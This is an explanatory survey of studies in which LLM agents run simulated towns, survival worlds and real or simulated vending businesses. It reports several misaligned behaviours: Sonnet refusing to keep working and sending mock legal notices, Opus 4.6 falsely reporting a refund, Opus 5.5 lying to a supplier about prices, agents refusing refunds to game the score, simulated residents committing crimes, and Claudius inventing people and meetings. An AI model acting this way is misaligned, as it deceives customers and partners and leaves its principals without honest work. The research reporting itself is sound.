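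The crime figures support part of the argument. The towns prohibited theft, violence and arson in writing but left the tools for all three available, and the Gemini residents used them 683 times. If the software had rejected those calls, there would have been no crimes. But the Claude residents committed none under the same written rules. No town had software that blocked the calls, so the experiment doesn't show what drawbacks blocking them would have or whether agents would find ways around it.

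A checker that blocks forbidden actions would not have prevented the deaths from lack of energy, because it cannot make an agent take an action it has neglected. Restricting the recharge tool to the home may even have made upkeep harder. To keep residents alive, the software would have to bring about a recharge, for instance by recharging them automatically below 20%, or by refusing every call except the walk home and the recharge. Engineers could verify a rule like that too, but Emergence AI does not argue for it, and it would not have helped a resident without credits.

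The company's explanation for the rule-breaking also fits its own logs poorly. According to Ziare.com, its chief executive said the original safety instructions get lost in the noise of long chains of decisions. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) similarly reports that the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok residents did not need a long run to become violent. The first punches came within hours of the start, and five residents had committed violations by the end of the first day. The harness also repeated the warnings against violence and theft in every prompt.

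### Later runs

Emergence AI has announced a second season with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 and another mixed town. Akkil and colleagues listed it as "coming soon" on their project page in June 2026. The Live Science article of 18 September covered only the first season, and no results from the second appear to be public. If the new GPT town survives, that will suggest that the first one failed because GPT-5-mini is a small, inexpensive model. It will not show which part of the task GPT-5-mini failed at unless the company also changes the prompt or the tools while keeping the model the same.

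## Other simulated worlds where agents must keep a resource up

The deaths in Emergence AI's towns may be due in large part to that platform's rules. Researchers have built other worlds, most of them much simpler, where agents must keep a resource from running out. Agents failed in several of these worlds, but not always because they neglected to maintain the resource.

### A society that spent its currency

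Tran built a simulated society, EMERGENCE, that seems to share only its name with Emergence AI's towns. Its 23 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as did the ten residents of Akkil and colleagues' Claude town, who all survived. Tran's agents used a currency, Spark, that shrank in their accounts over time. Over 150 cycles, 18 of the 23 ran too low on Spark and went dormant.

The shrinkage alone could not have done this, because the software calculates in whole numbers and drops fractions. Take an invented rate of 5% per cycle. An agent with 100 Spark loses 5. An agent with 19 Spark should lose 0.95, but the software drops the fraction and the agent loses nothing. For a decay rate r,

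loss per cycle = r × balance, rounded down

which is zero once the balance is below 1/r. (The rounding has to apply to the loss. If the software rounded down the remaining balance instead, the last unit would disappear too.) An agent that did nothing would therefore keep a small balance indefinitely, and the 18 dormant agents must have spent the rest themselves.

The agents overspent on public life. They wrote a constitution that protected minorities, amended it four times and produced 842 cultural works, until they could no longer afford to take part in their own institutions. In EMERGENCE, unlike in Emergence AI's towns, activity drained the account and resting was safe. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 built elaborate institutions in both worlds, which seems to have been harmless in the towns but ruinous in EMERGENCE.

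The agents may have failed at upkeep, or the economy may have left them little choice. Tran calculates that the economy ran a structural deficit and had only one Nash equilibrium, in which every agent rests. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The agents did converge on resting, but too late for most of them. Tran also tests the collapse against five theories of institutions, including Hardin's tragedy of the commons, and all seven predictions fit. But a single run can fit many theories, and Tran calls for repeats with other models and settings.

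The collapse came after a period of apparent success, but this could happen without the agents getting worse over time. An agent that overspends by the same small amount every cycle can keep going until its money runs out. The data include 1,538 transcripts of agents' deliberations. If each active agent produced one per cycle, the five survivors account for 750 of them, and the other 18 agents lasted about 44 cycles on average, which would be long enough for a steady deficit to empty an account.

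### Agents that fed themselves

The best counter-evidence comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), a study of agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. The prompt includes the agent's current energy level at each step and the rule that an agent dies if its energy drops below zero, but no instruction to survive.

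The agents mostly fed themselves. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o-mini, an older small OpenAI model. In solo runs of 200 steps, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents multiplied for 200 steps with very few deaths, and other groups ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers give no starvation rate, but they write that they rarely saw agents ignore energy sources. A small model can therefore respond sensibly to an energy gauge for at least a few hundred steps.

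This task is much easier than the one in Emergence AI's towns. The prompt lists the coordinates of every energy source in view, and an agent eats by stepping onto one, which gives it enough energy for 25 moves. It doesn't have to return home or buy anything. But when the researchers drew the same surroundings as a map made of text characters instead of listing coordinates, the agents collected only a third to a half as much energy. If turning a map into a move was that hard for these models, the missing directions in Emergence World's prompt may have been a serious obstacle for GPT-5-mini.

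In one printed example, an agent with 343 units of energy and ten sources in view decides to stay where it is and continue its "environmental assessment". Its notes from the previous three steps are almost identical. It had enough energy to wait for well over a hundred steps, so this was harmless at the time. An agent that kept copying the same note would eventually run out of energy with sources nearby, although nothing in the study indicates that this one did.

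### Agents that managed and then stopped

An agent that never recharges may not know how, so only an agent that keeps the resource up for a while and then stops can show an effect of duration. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) has the clearest examples, because its simulated world contains almost nothing except that task.

Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, attempted each task in ten trials of 100 steps. In the simplest task, the model had to hold one number near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At every step, the prompt gave the current value and a reward, which fell if the number was too low or too high. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

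With two numbers to look after, both models failed systematically, even though the numbers did not affect each other. The printed steps follow one rule for each number:

new distance from target = old distance + amount the model adds + random change

The right policy is to add the shortfall when a number is below its target and add nothing when it is above. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did roughly this for about 40 steps, then began adding 3 or 4 units per step to a number that was already high enough. In another, it increased the amount it added by 5 units at almost every step. At step 99 it added 325 to a number that was already more than 10,000 above its target.

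A separate task had no targets. The model could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two goods, and extra units of the same good earned less and less, so it paid to keep the two in balance. These are the main examples that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print:

| Model and trial | Task | Start of the failure, by their labels | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, trial 6 | Two targets | Step 31 | One number 10,978 above target |
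| GPT-4o mini, trial 4 | Two targets | Step 42 | One number 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, trial 2 | Two targets | Step 67 | One number 131 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trial 4 | Two goods | Step 11 | 1,076 of one good, 154 of the other |
| GPT-4o mini, trial 7 | Two goods, with a hint to balance them | Step 6 | 1,105 of one good, 125 of the other |

Trial 4 of each model is a better example of a competent start that didn't last than trials 2 and 7. In trial 2, the number was already 48 above its target at step 62. The model then held back for several steps and let it fall to 31 before adding again. In trial 7, the model chose an even split only once, at the first step, and had completely abandoned one good by the sixth.

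Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates, since they wanted to illustrate the failures rather than rank the models. Some trials went well to the end, but they report that a model that had gone wrong usually did not recover. The task is partly responsible, because the printed steps contain no negative amounts. A model that had overshot could apparently only stop adding and wait for chance to bring the number down, but it kept adding.

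Most of the printed failures are overfeeding, which is closer to reordering stock that is already on the shelf than to letting a battery run flat. Neglect also occurred. In their post about the same tests, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta define neglect as no longer correcting a number when random changes move it away from its target. This happened to one of the two numbers in some trials and to both in one trial. The paper suggests that neglect regularly accompanied overfeeding, while the post says "sometimes". In the printed rows from GPT-4o mini, the second number stays within about 12 units of its target.

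These failures can't be due to lost information, because the models had the current values in front of them at each step and the context window was far from full. The failures also didn't take weeks to develop. They appeared within 70 short steps, and in one case within six. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, but have not tested, is "self-imitation drift", in which a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. No results for 2026 models on these tasks appear to be public, so it is unclear whether current models still fail this way.

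### What a change of instructions did

In *BioBlue*, a hint that the two goods needed balancing improved results considerably, although trial 7 still failed. In other studies, changes to the prompt made agents worse at keeping the resource up.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a grid world with 20 starting agents. They have to find food, and each prompt includes the agent's remaining energy and remaining lifetime. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero or after 100 steps, whichever comes first, so the population lasts only if agents also spend energy on having offspring. They can write notes and leave them on the grid for others to read. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small model from early 2025. (The paper opens with a line by an agent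 on the newer GPT-5.1, but the survival figures all come from the DeepSeek model.)

| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance, one step of history | 1,671 |
| Prompt contains only the physical rules | 1,590 |
| Prompt encourages creativity and innovation | 108 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 |
| Last 20 steps, with plentiful food | 419 |
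| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 |

Encouraging creativity cut the population's survival time by more than nine tenths, to 108 steps. Each agent wrote almost twice as many notes as in the standard version (9.6 against 5.3), and the researchers conclude that the agents neglected both foraging and reproduction. Kozobarich, in her summary of the study, mentions only the time lost for gathering resources and finding their way around, but reproduction probably mattered at least as much. Agents have a lifespan of 100 steps, so a population without births dies out by step 100 however well it eats, and this one lasted only 8 steps longer. Agents start with 50 units of energy and lose some at every step, so those still alive near the end had presumably eaten. The model used to label the agents' behaviour recorded only about one act of reproduction per 55 agents.

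These agents hardly ever did the chore, so they did not lose a skill over time. No agent needed offspring for its own survival. A run of 3,000 steps spans at least 30 generations, each with a very short memory, so it does not test one agent over that length.

Populations of agents that saw 20 steps of their past lasted less than half as long as populations of agents that saw only one, and making food plentiful did not help. *TerraLingua* attributes this to a heavier cognitive load. Self-imitation could also explain it, since a longer history gives the model more of its own actions to copy. An experiment could distinguish the two by showing agents 20 steps of observations without their past actions.

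Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt also included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore probably went from five attacks to one, and some of that drop may be due to luck.

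They also told agents to fetch a treasure and put a lethal poison zone in the way. GPT-4o, which always complied when the path was safe, did so in only a third of these trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Some models will therefore carry out an assigned task despite an explicit warning of death, although this test involves a choice about a visible danger rather than upkeep.

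The largest differences come from a game about a shared resource. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (presented in July 2025), Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had between 5 and 30 GPT-4o-mini agents build industry and weapons for up to 100 turns. Polluting industry and weapons use up a common stock of 2,000 blocks that represents the biosphere, and everybody loses if it reaches zero. Agents can restore the stock by giving up some of their clean production.

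When every agent's prompt contained a "green" strategy, several agents survived to the end in all 50 runs. With no strategy in the prompt, this happened in 38.78% of runs, and in the rest the agents died out. When the researchers distributed seven strategies among the agents, some very aggressive, coexistence was rare, and the spread of the reported figures implies that it occurred in only two of the 50 runs.

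Unlike Emergence World's line about energy, the green strategy includes an explicit instruction for upkeep, which is to use clean industry mainly to restore the biosphere. The instruction worked this well only when every agent had it. In the games with seven strategies, the green agents survived for the shortest time on average, because restoring the biosphere left them with few weapons against their neighbours.

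The agents also received a forecast of the stock, which covered between one and ten turns, chosen at random for each run. In the runs without a strategy, the forecast averaged 7.2 turns when the agents survived and 3.4 when they died out. Bertolotti and colleagues added this set of runs only after seeing how much the strategies mattered, but the gap is large, and the random assignment makes it likely that longer forecasts helped. A forecast tells agents about a delayed consequence while they still have time to act. Nobody has tested whether more residents of Emergence AI's towns would have gone home to recharge if they had been given an estimate of the hours left.

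## A simulated vending business run for months

Running a vending machine is almost entirely easy, routine work, such as ordering drinks before they run out, stocking the machine, collecting the cash and paying the rent. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave this job to nine language models in a simulation by their company, Andon Labs. The best model more than quadrupled its starting capital on average, but six of the nine had at least one run in which they sold nothing.

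### How the business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day for the machine, so an agent that did nothing could keep paying for 250 days. The machine has 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. Making a sale takes several steps:

1. The agent uses a search engine to find popular products and wholesalers near its address.
2. It emails the wholesalers to ask what they sell. Overnight, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes their replies, using real information about each company.
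3. It orders by email, giving the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge.
4. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and an email announces that they are available.
5. The agent instructs a second agent, which stands in for a person on site, to move the goods from storage into the machine. The second agent also sets the prices and collects the cash.

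Once a day, the software calculates the sales of each product:

units sold = base sales × price effect × weekday, month and weather effects × variety effect + random noise

GPT-4o sets the base sales, a reference price and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales fall as the price rises. Good pricing therefore helps, but sales cannot exceed the number of units in the machine.

Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning, when the agent receives a sales report and notice of any new email. The prompt includes only the last 30,000 tokens of the run. Older text drops out without a summary, but the agent can save things in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a database that it can search by meaning. All three have unlimited space, but the agent sees what it has saved there only if it looks it up.

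A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and its unsold goods at wholesale price.

### How much the runs differed

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job.

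| | Mean net worth | Net worth in worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 | 57 |
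| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

The same model's results varied widely between runs, which the means don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the three successful runs must have averaged at least $3,370. In at least one of the unsuccessful runs, the agent sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in four runs out of five, GPT-4o mini in two and Gemini 1.5 Flash in one. Five runs per model are too few to show that o3-mini is more reliable than Sonnet.

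Some bad management also doesn't show up in net worth, because buying unneeded goods doesn't lower it. In Sonnet's best run, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not Sonnet's best run.

The human baseline is a single five-hour attempt by someone who knew nothing about the task beforehand. The participant reached day 67 and was still selling. o3-mini finished with slightly more money on average, but its runs lasted longer, averaging at least 86 days. Its average gain of $407 therefore comes to less than $5 a day, while the human made a little over $5. We can't tell from one attempt how much human results vary. The participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they tried, which is plausible but untested.

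### A failed run from its first mistake

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered goods, wrongly believed they had arrived, and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The second agent reported errors because the goods were not in storage. Most of the failures Backlund and Petersson read began this way. A supplier's confirmation gives an expected delivery date, and the agent tries to restock that morning, but the goods may come later in the day.

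At this point the business was fine. The agent had only to wait for the delivery email or look in storage again that afternoon.

The agent treated the errors as a system failure. It had also misread the rules and wrote that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would do that. By message 190 of 1,076, it was searching for emergency contacts, and it soon emailed an executive team about imminent collapse. At message 245, it sent a notice that the business was closing. The notice had no effect on the simulation, which kept charging $2 a day. The agent reported the fee as unauthorised and, at message 359, wrote to the FBI about financial crime. At message 391, with nearly two thirds of the log still to come, it refused to continue. The harness kept sending the same instruction to use its tools, and the agent replied with more refusals and mock legal notices,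 then finally with an empty message.

By its own count at message 411, the agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It could therefore have recovered long after the first error, even after announcing the closure, by checking storage and filling the machine. The agent's failure to recheck the false delivery record did far more damage than the record itself.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same mistake in a simpler form. It checked storage once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods did arrive, but Haiku emailed the supplier every day, setting deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one of these emails, it counted 77 days of fees.

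In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. It later began writing sentences such as "Advancing the simulation to the next day" without making the tool call needed to advance it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. A harness could catch this failure by detecting such sentences and returning an error that explains the correct format, but the harness in this run only repeated its general instruction to use tools.

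One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed, and it produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At message 1,081, it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to restock. It then had the machine filled and made some sales. It had received that email long before, so it could have resumed much earlier.

### What the memory tests rule out

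Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input cannot by itself explain the decline in sales. If agents failed because old text drops out of the prompt, sales should stop around the time the memory fills up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the average dates of these two events was only 0.167.

That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Its mean and worst results are identical, which suggests that its row represents a single run. The correlation for the other eight models is about 0.81. Even so, it doesn't show that full memory causes failure, because an agent in a loop can write a lot of text in a few simulated days and fill its memory early. The averages also mix runs that failed in the second week with runs that went well for months. Comparing the day sales stopped with the day memory filled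 in each run would be a much better test.

Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, but its memory was not full until day 32. The failed Sonnet run was in trouble by message 190, within its first 18 days, while Sonnet's memory usually filled around day 51. Losing earlier text is therefore unlikely to have caused these failures. Input length is also a poor explanation for the later failures, because the input stopped growing at 30,000 tokens and all of these models could accept at least 100,000.

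However, lost text may still have contributed to later failures. If a supplier's address drops out of the prompt, the agent will not need it until the next order, which may be weeks away. The text that remains may also contribute, because a prompt full of complaints about a missing delivery gives the model many examples of complaining to continue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggested a similar kind of self-imitation for their runaway agents.

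Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, with five runs for each size. The agents with more memory did worse. In *TerraLingua*, populations also died out sooner when agents saw more of their past. A larger window alone probably would not have fixed the problem for GPT-4o mini. It is less clear how much harm the extra memory did, because this model's results varied so much at a single setting. A stronger model might benefit from the extra text.

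The agents with small memories did not compensate by taking more notes. Agents used the memory tools about equally at all three memory sizes. Sonnet, with the standard memory, wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read any of these summaries.

Another variation removed the daily fee for running the machine. GPT-4o mini did not sell more without it and tended to skip from one day to the next, so the fee was not what stopped the model from selling.

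### A harder version and rising scores

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run covers a full simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. Suppliers may now overcharge, swap products or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs took these complications from its real vending machines. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so an agent can no longer raise it by filling the storage room.

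Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders than in the original. Any improvement since early 2025 may therefore be due partly to these tools and partly to better models, and dollar scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Scores in the new version rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site. Claude Opus 4.7 and then Claude Opus 5 passed $10,000, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that scores among the leading models are rising by $822 a month.

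Newer models do not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol came second overall with $14,428. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported a similar decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

Even the best agents probably make far less money than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. This figure is a calculation about a strategy, unlike the result from the person who played the original for five hours.

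### Whether agents still collapse

An average can hide a collapse, as Sonnet's did in 2025. The leaderboard also gives a ± figure for each model, and this is enough to check the top ten. If the figure is a standard error, which is the reading that allows the widest spread, then for n runs

lowest possible result = average − (n − 1) × standard error

An agent reaches this limit only if one run does badly and all the others end with the same balance. The leaderboard lists its averages as covering five runs, but a chart in the September post lists several of the same averages as covering six. The table uses six because that gives a lower limit than five.

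| Model | Average balance | ± | Lowest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $10,145 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $712 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $5,032 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $2,929 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $1,027 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | $2,894 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | $4,229 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $1,183 |
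| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $794 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | $5,478 |

None of these runs can have ended below the starting $500, and most of the real minimums are probably much higher than the limits. The top ten therefore include no run like Sonnet's, where the agent gave up without selling anything. An agent might still have gone off course for some weeks and recovered. But Andon Labs reports that the best models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of decline, whereas in 2025 every model's tool use fell over time.

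However, some of the other models among the 63 on the leaderboard do very badly. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, little better than an agent that did nothing, which would run out of money after 250 days. The average does not show whether the model neglected the machine or traded at a loss. Collapses, in the broad sense of losing nearly everything, have become rarer but still happen.

A separate test with newer models supports the same conclusion. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each of five models in charge of 20 vending machines with one shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start. Each model had three runs, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital.

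One episode closely resembles the mistake that ruined the 2025 runs. On day 170, an agent using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way and the warehouse did not have enough of the products. The software rejected all 49 transfers. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which Sonnet and Haiku had failed to do.

The same study found less dramatic upkeep failures. On day 163, an agent on GLM-5.3-Flash requested four transfers that the warehouse could not fill. It corrected the request, then made the same four mistakes five days later. In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order of 21 products six times in about a month. Each order included 80 units of a product that had not sold in that period, although the warehouse already held 2,158 units. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower near the end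 than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that demand conditions and stock levels also changed, so the decline may not mean that the agents got worse.

### What a higher profit measures

An agent's profit on a product is, roughly,

profit = units sold × (selling price − purchase price) − fees, refunds and lost stock

Upkeep mainly affects the number of units sold, because customers cannot buy from an empty slot. Once an agent keeps the machine full nearly all the time, it can gain little more from better upkeep, but it can still gain a lot from buying stock at lower prices.

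Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Assuming a selling price of $3, that would raise the profit per can by 21%, from $1.65 to $2.00, even if the agent restocked exactly as before. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 paying $2.40 for a can, which would leave a profit of 60 cents at the same selling price.

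According to Andon Labs, the top models use tools steadily throughout the year and get good purchase prices. The scores do not separate the effects of these two traits. But if the leading models all work steadily, much of the remaining difference between them probably comes from buying and pricing.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which draws on a post by Andon Labs. The agent bargained weakly and missed the wholesale discount by placing small orders. It also suspected that it was in a test, and treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It recalled from the original paper that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. Knowing the design did not help it much, but future scores may partly reflect what a model has read about the test.

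Scoring agents by their bank balance can even reward neglect, because refunds are part of running a shop but each one lowers the score. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 refuses refunds and that Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. The prompt states that only the final bank balance counts, so this behaviour follows the scoring rule, but it would be a poor way to run a real shop.

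*AutoVend* comes closer to measuring upkeep because it fixes purchase prices and records how full the shelves are. It also compares the models with a simple program that estimates demand from the last 30 days and restocks each site weekly.

| Operator | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% |
| Simple program | 211 | – | 65% |
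| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices for the goods it had on display and wasted the least stock, but finished fourth among the five models. Its machines were completely empty on about a quarter of all machine-days. Shi and colleagues found that this often happened while suitable products were in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the worst prices by the same measure, yet it added more than four times as much to its starting capital as Claude did. Each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, and DeepSeek's results show that keeping machines full was not enough to do well. In one run, its agent paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

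## Real businesses run by agents

After releasing Vending-Bench, Andon Labs put agents in charge of real vending machines. The best-known was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed this shop for about a month. The agent reordered products when they ran low, but it lost money because it priced goods badly and customers talked it into discounts.

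### Who did what in the shop

Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Its prompt made it the owner of the business, set profit as the goal and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It decided what to sell, at what price and when to reorder, and it answered customers on Slack, the office's chat program. It could search the web, write emails, change checkout prices and keep notes, for example on the current balance and expected cash flow.

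Andon Labs staff did the physical work. According to the prompt, they would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. They also played the wholesaler without the agent knowing. The agent's email tool could not send real emails.

### Restocking, pricing and discounts

Anthropic reports that the agent monitored its inventory and reordered in time, which is the main upkeep task of a shop. None of the published failures began with a forgotten order.

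The closest thing to an upkeep failure was that, for a time, the agent told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. A shop has to collect its money, but this looks more like a false record than a skipped chore, because the agent could have kept the correct account in its notes. The report doesn't give the duration of the error or the amount of money it cost.

Other losses came from poor judgement. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The agent raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, the agent quoted prices for metal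 cubes without looking up what they cost. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came from buying many of these cubes and selling them at a loss.

Customers also persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. That discount removes all profit on any product with a margin of 25% or less. On a can that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, it cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents.

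An employee questioned this policy, and the agent eventually announced that it would simplify its prices and end the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. This failure matters most for long runs, because the agent had reached a sensible decision and did not stick to it. It may have failed to save or reread the decision, or it may have had the decision in its context window and given in to the next request anyway. Anthropic describes memory as a substantial challenge and also suspects that training Claude to be helpful made the agent too eager to agree. The agent's prompt at the time of the first new discount would show whether the decision was in its context window.

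A rule against discounts is also harder to keep than a weekly chore, because customers can test it many times a day. Once the agent makes one exception, other customers can cite it, as some did here to get lower prices.

### The agent that took itself for a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

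Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a delivery. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. That meeting never took place either. The agent gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

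Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It notes that parts of the setup were deceptive, because the agent's instructions described email but it was using Slack. The episode began like the failed runs in Vending-Bench, where an agent with a false belief about a delivery treated the resulting errors as a crisis. People in the office contradicted the agent's false belief almost at once, but this made its behavior worse at first. It then recovered by means of a second false record, which is not a reliable way to recover.

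### Seven machines by August 2025

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of several AI and AI-related companies. Six language models had run the machines, which had served more than 500 customers and made over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. In the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. The shop avoided bankruptcy because people with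 authority over the agent were available and the customers were not going to sue.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, whether the reminder came from staff or from a well-meaning customer. All the agents had that goal from the start, but the reminders repeated it at the end of a context window otherwise full of customers' requests.

The report also says that agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders. Andon Labs explains that the correct information may no longer fit in the context window, or the agent may fail to check it with a tool. The agent usually apologised and corrected itself, but only after someone complained.

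In another deployment, customers were waiting for refunds that only Andon Labs staff could issue, and staff did not respond for some time. After about half an hour by its own count, a supervising agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis and the annihilation of its business. It also created many useless notes and tasks. The delay was not its fault, and all it could sensibly do was wait or ask again later. Andon Labs writes that such language seems to escalate over time as models talk to themselves and each other, and that in extreme cases agents stop using their tools efficiently. A short wait can therefore lead an agent to neglect work it could still do.

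### What the second phase changed

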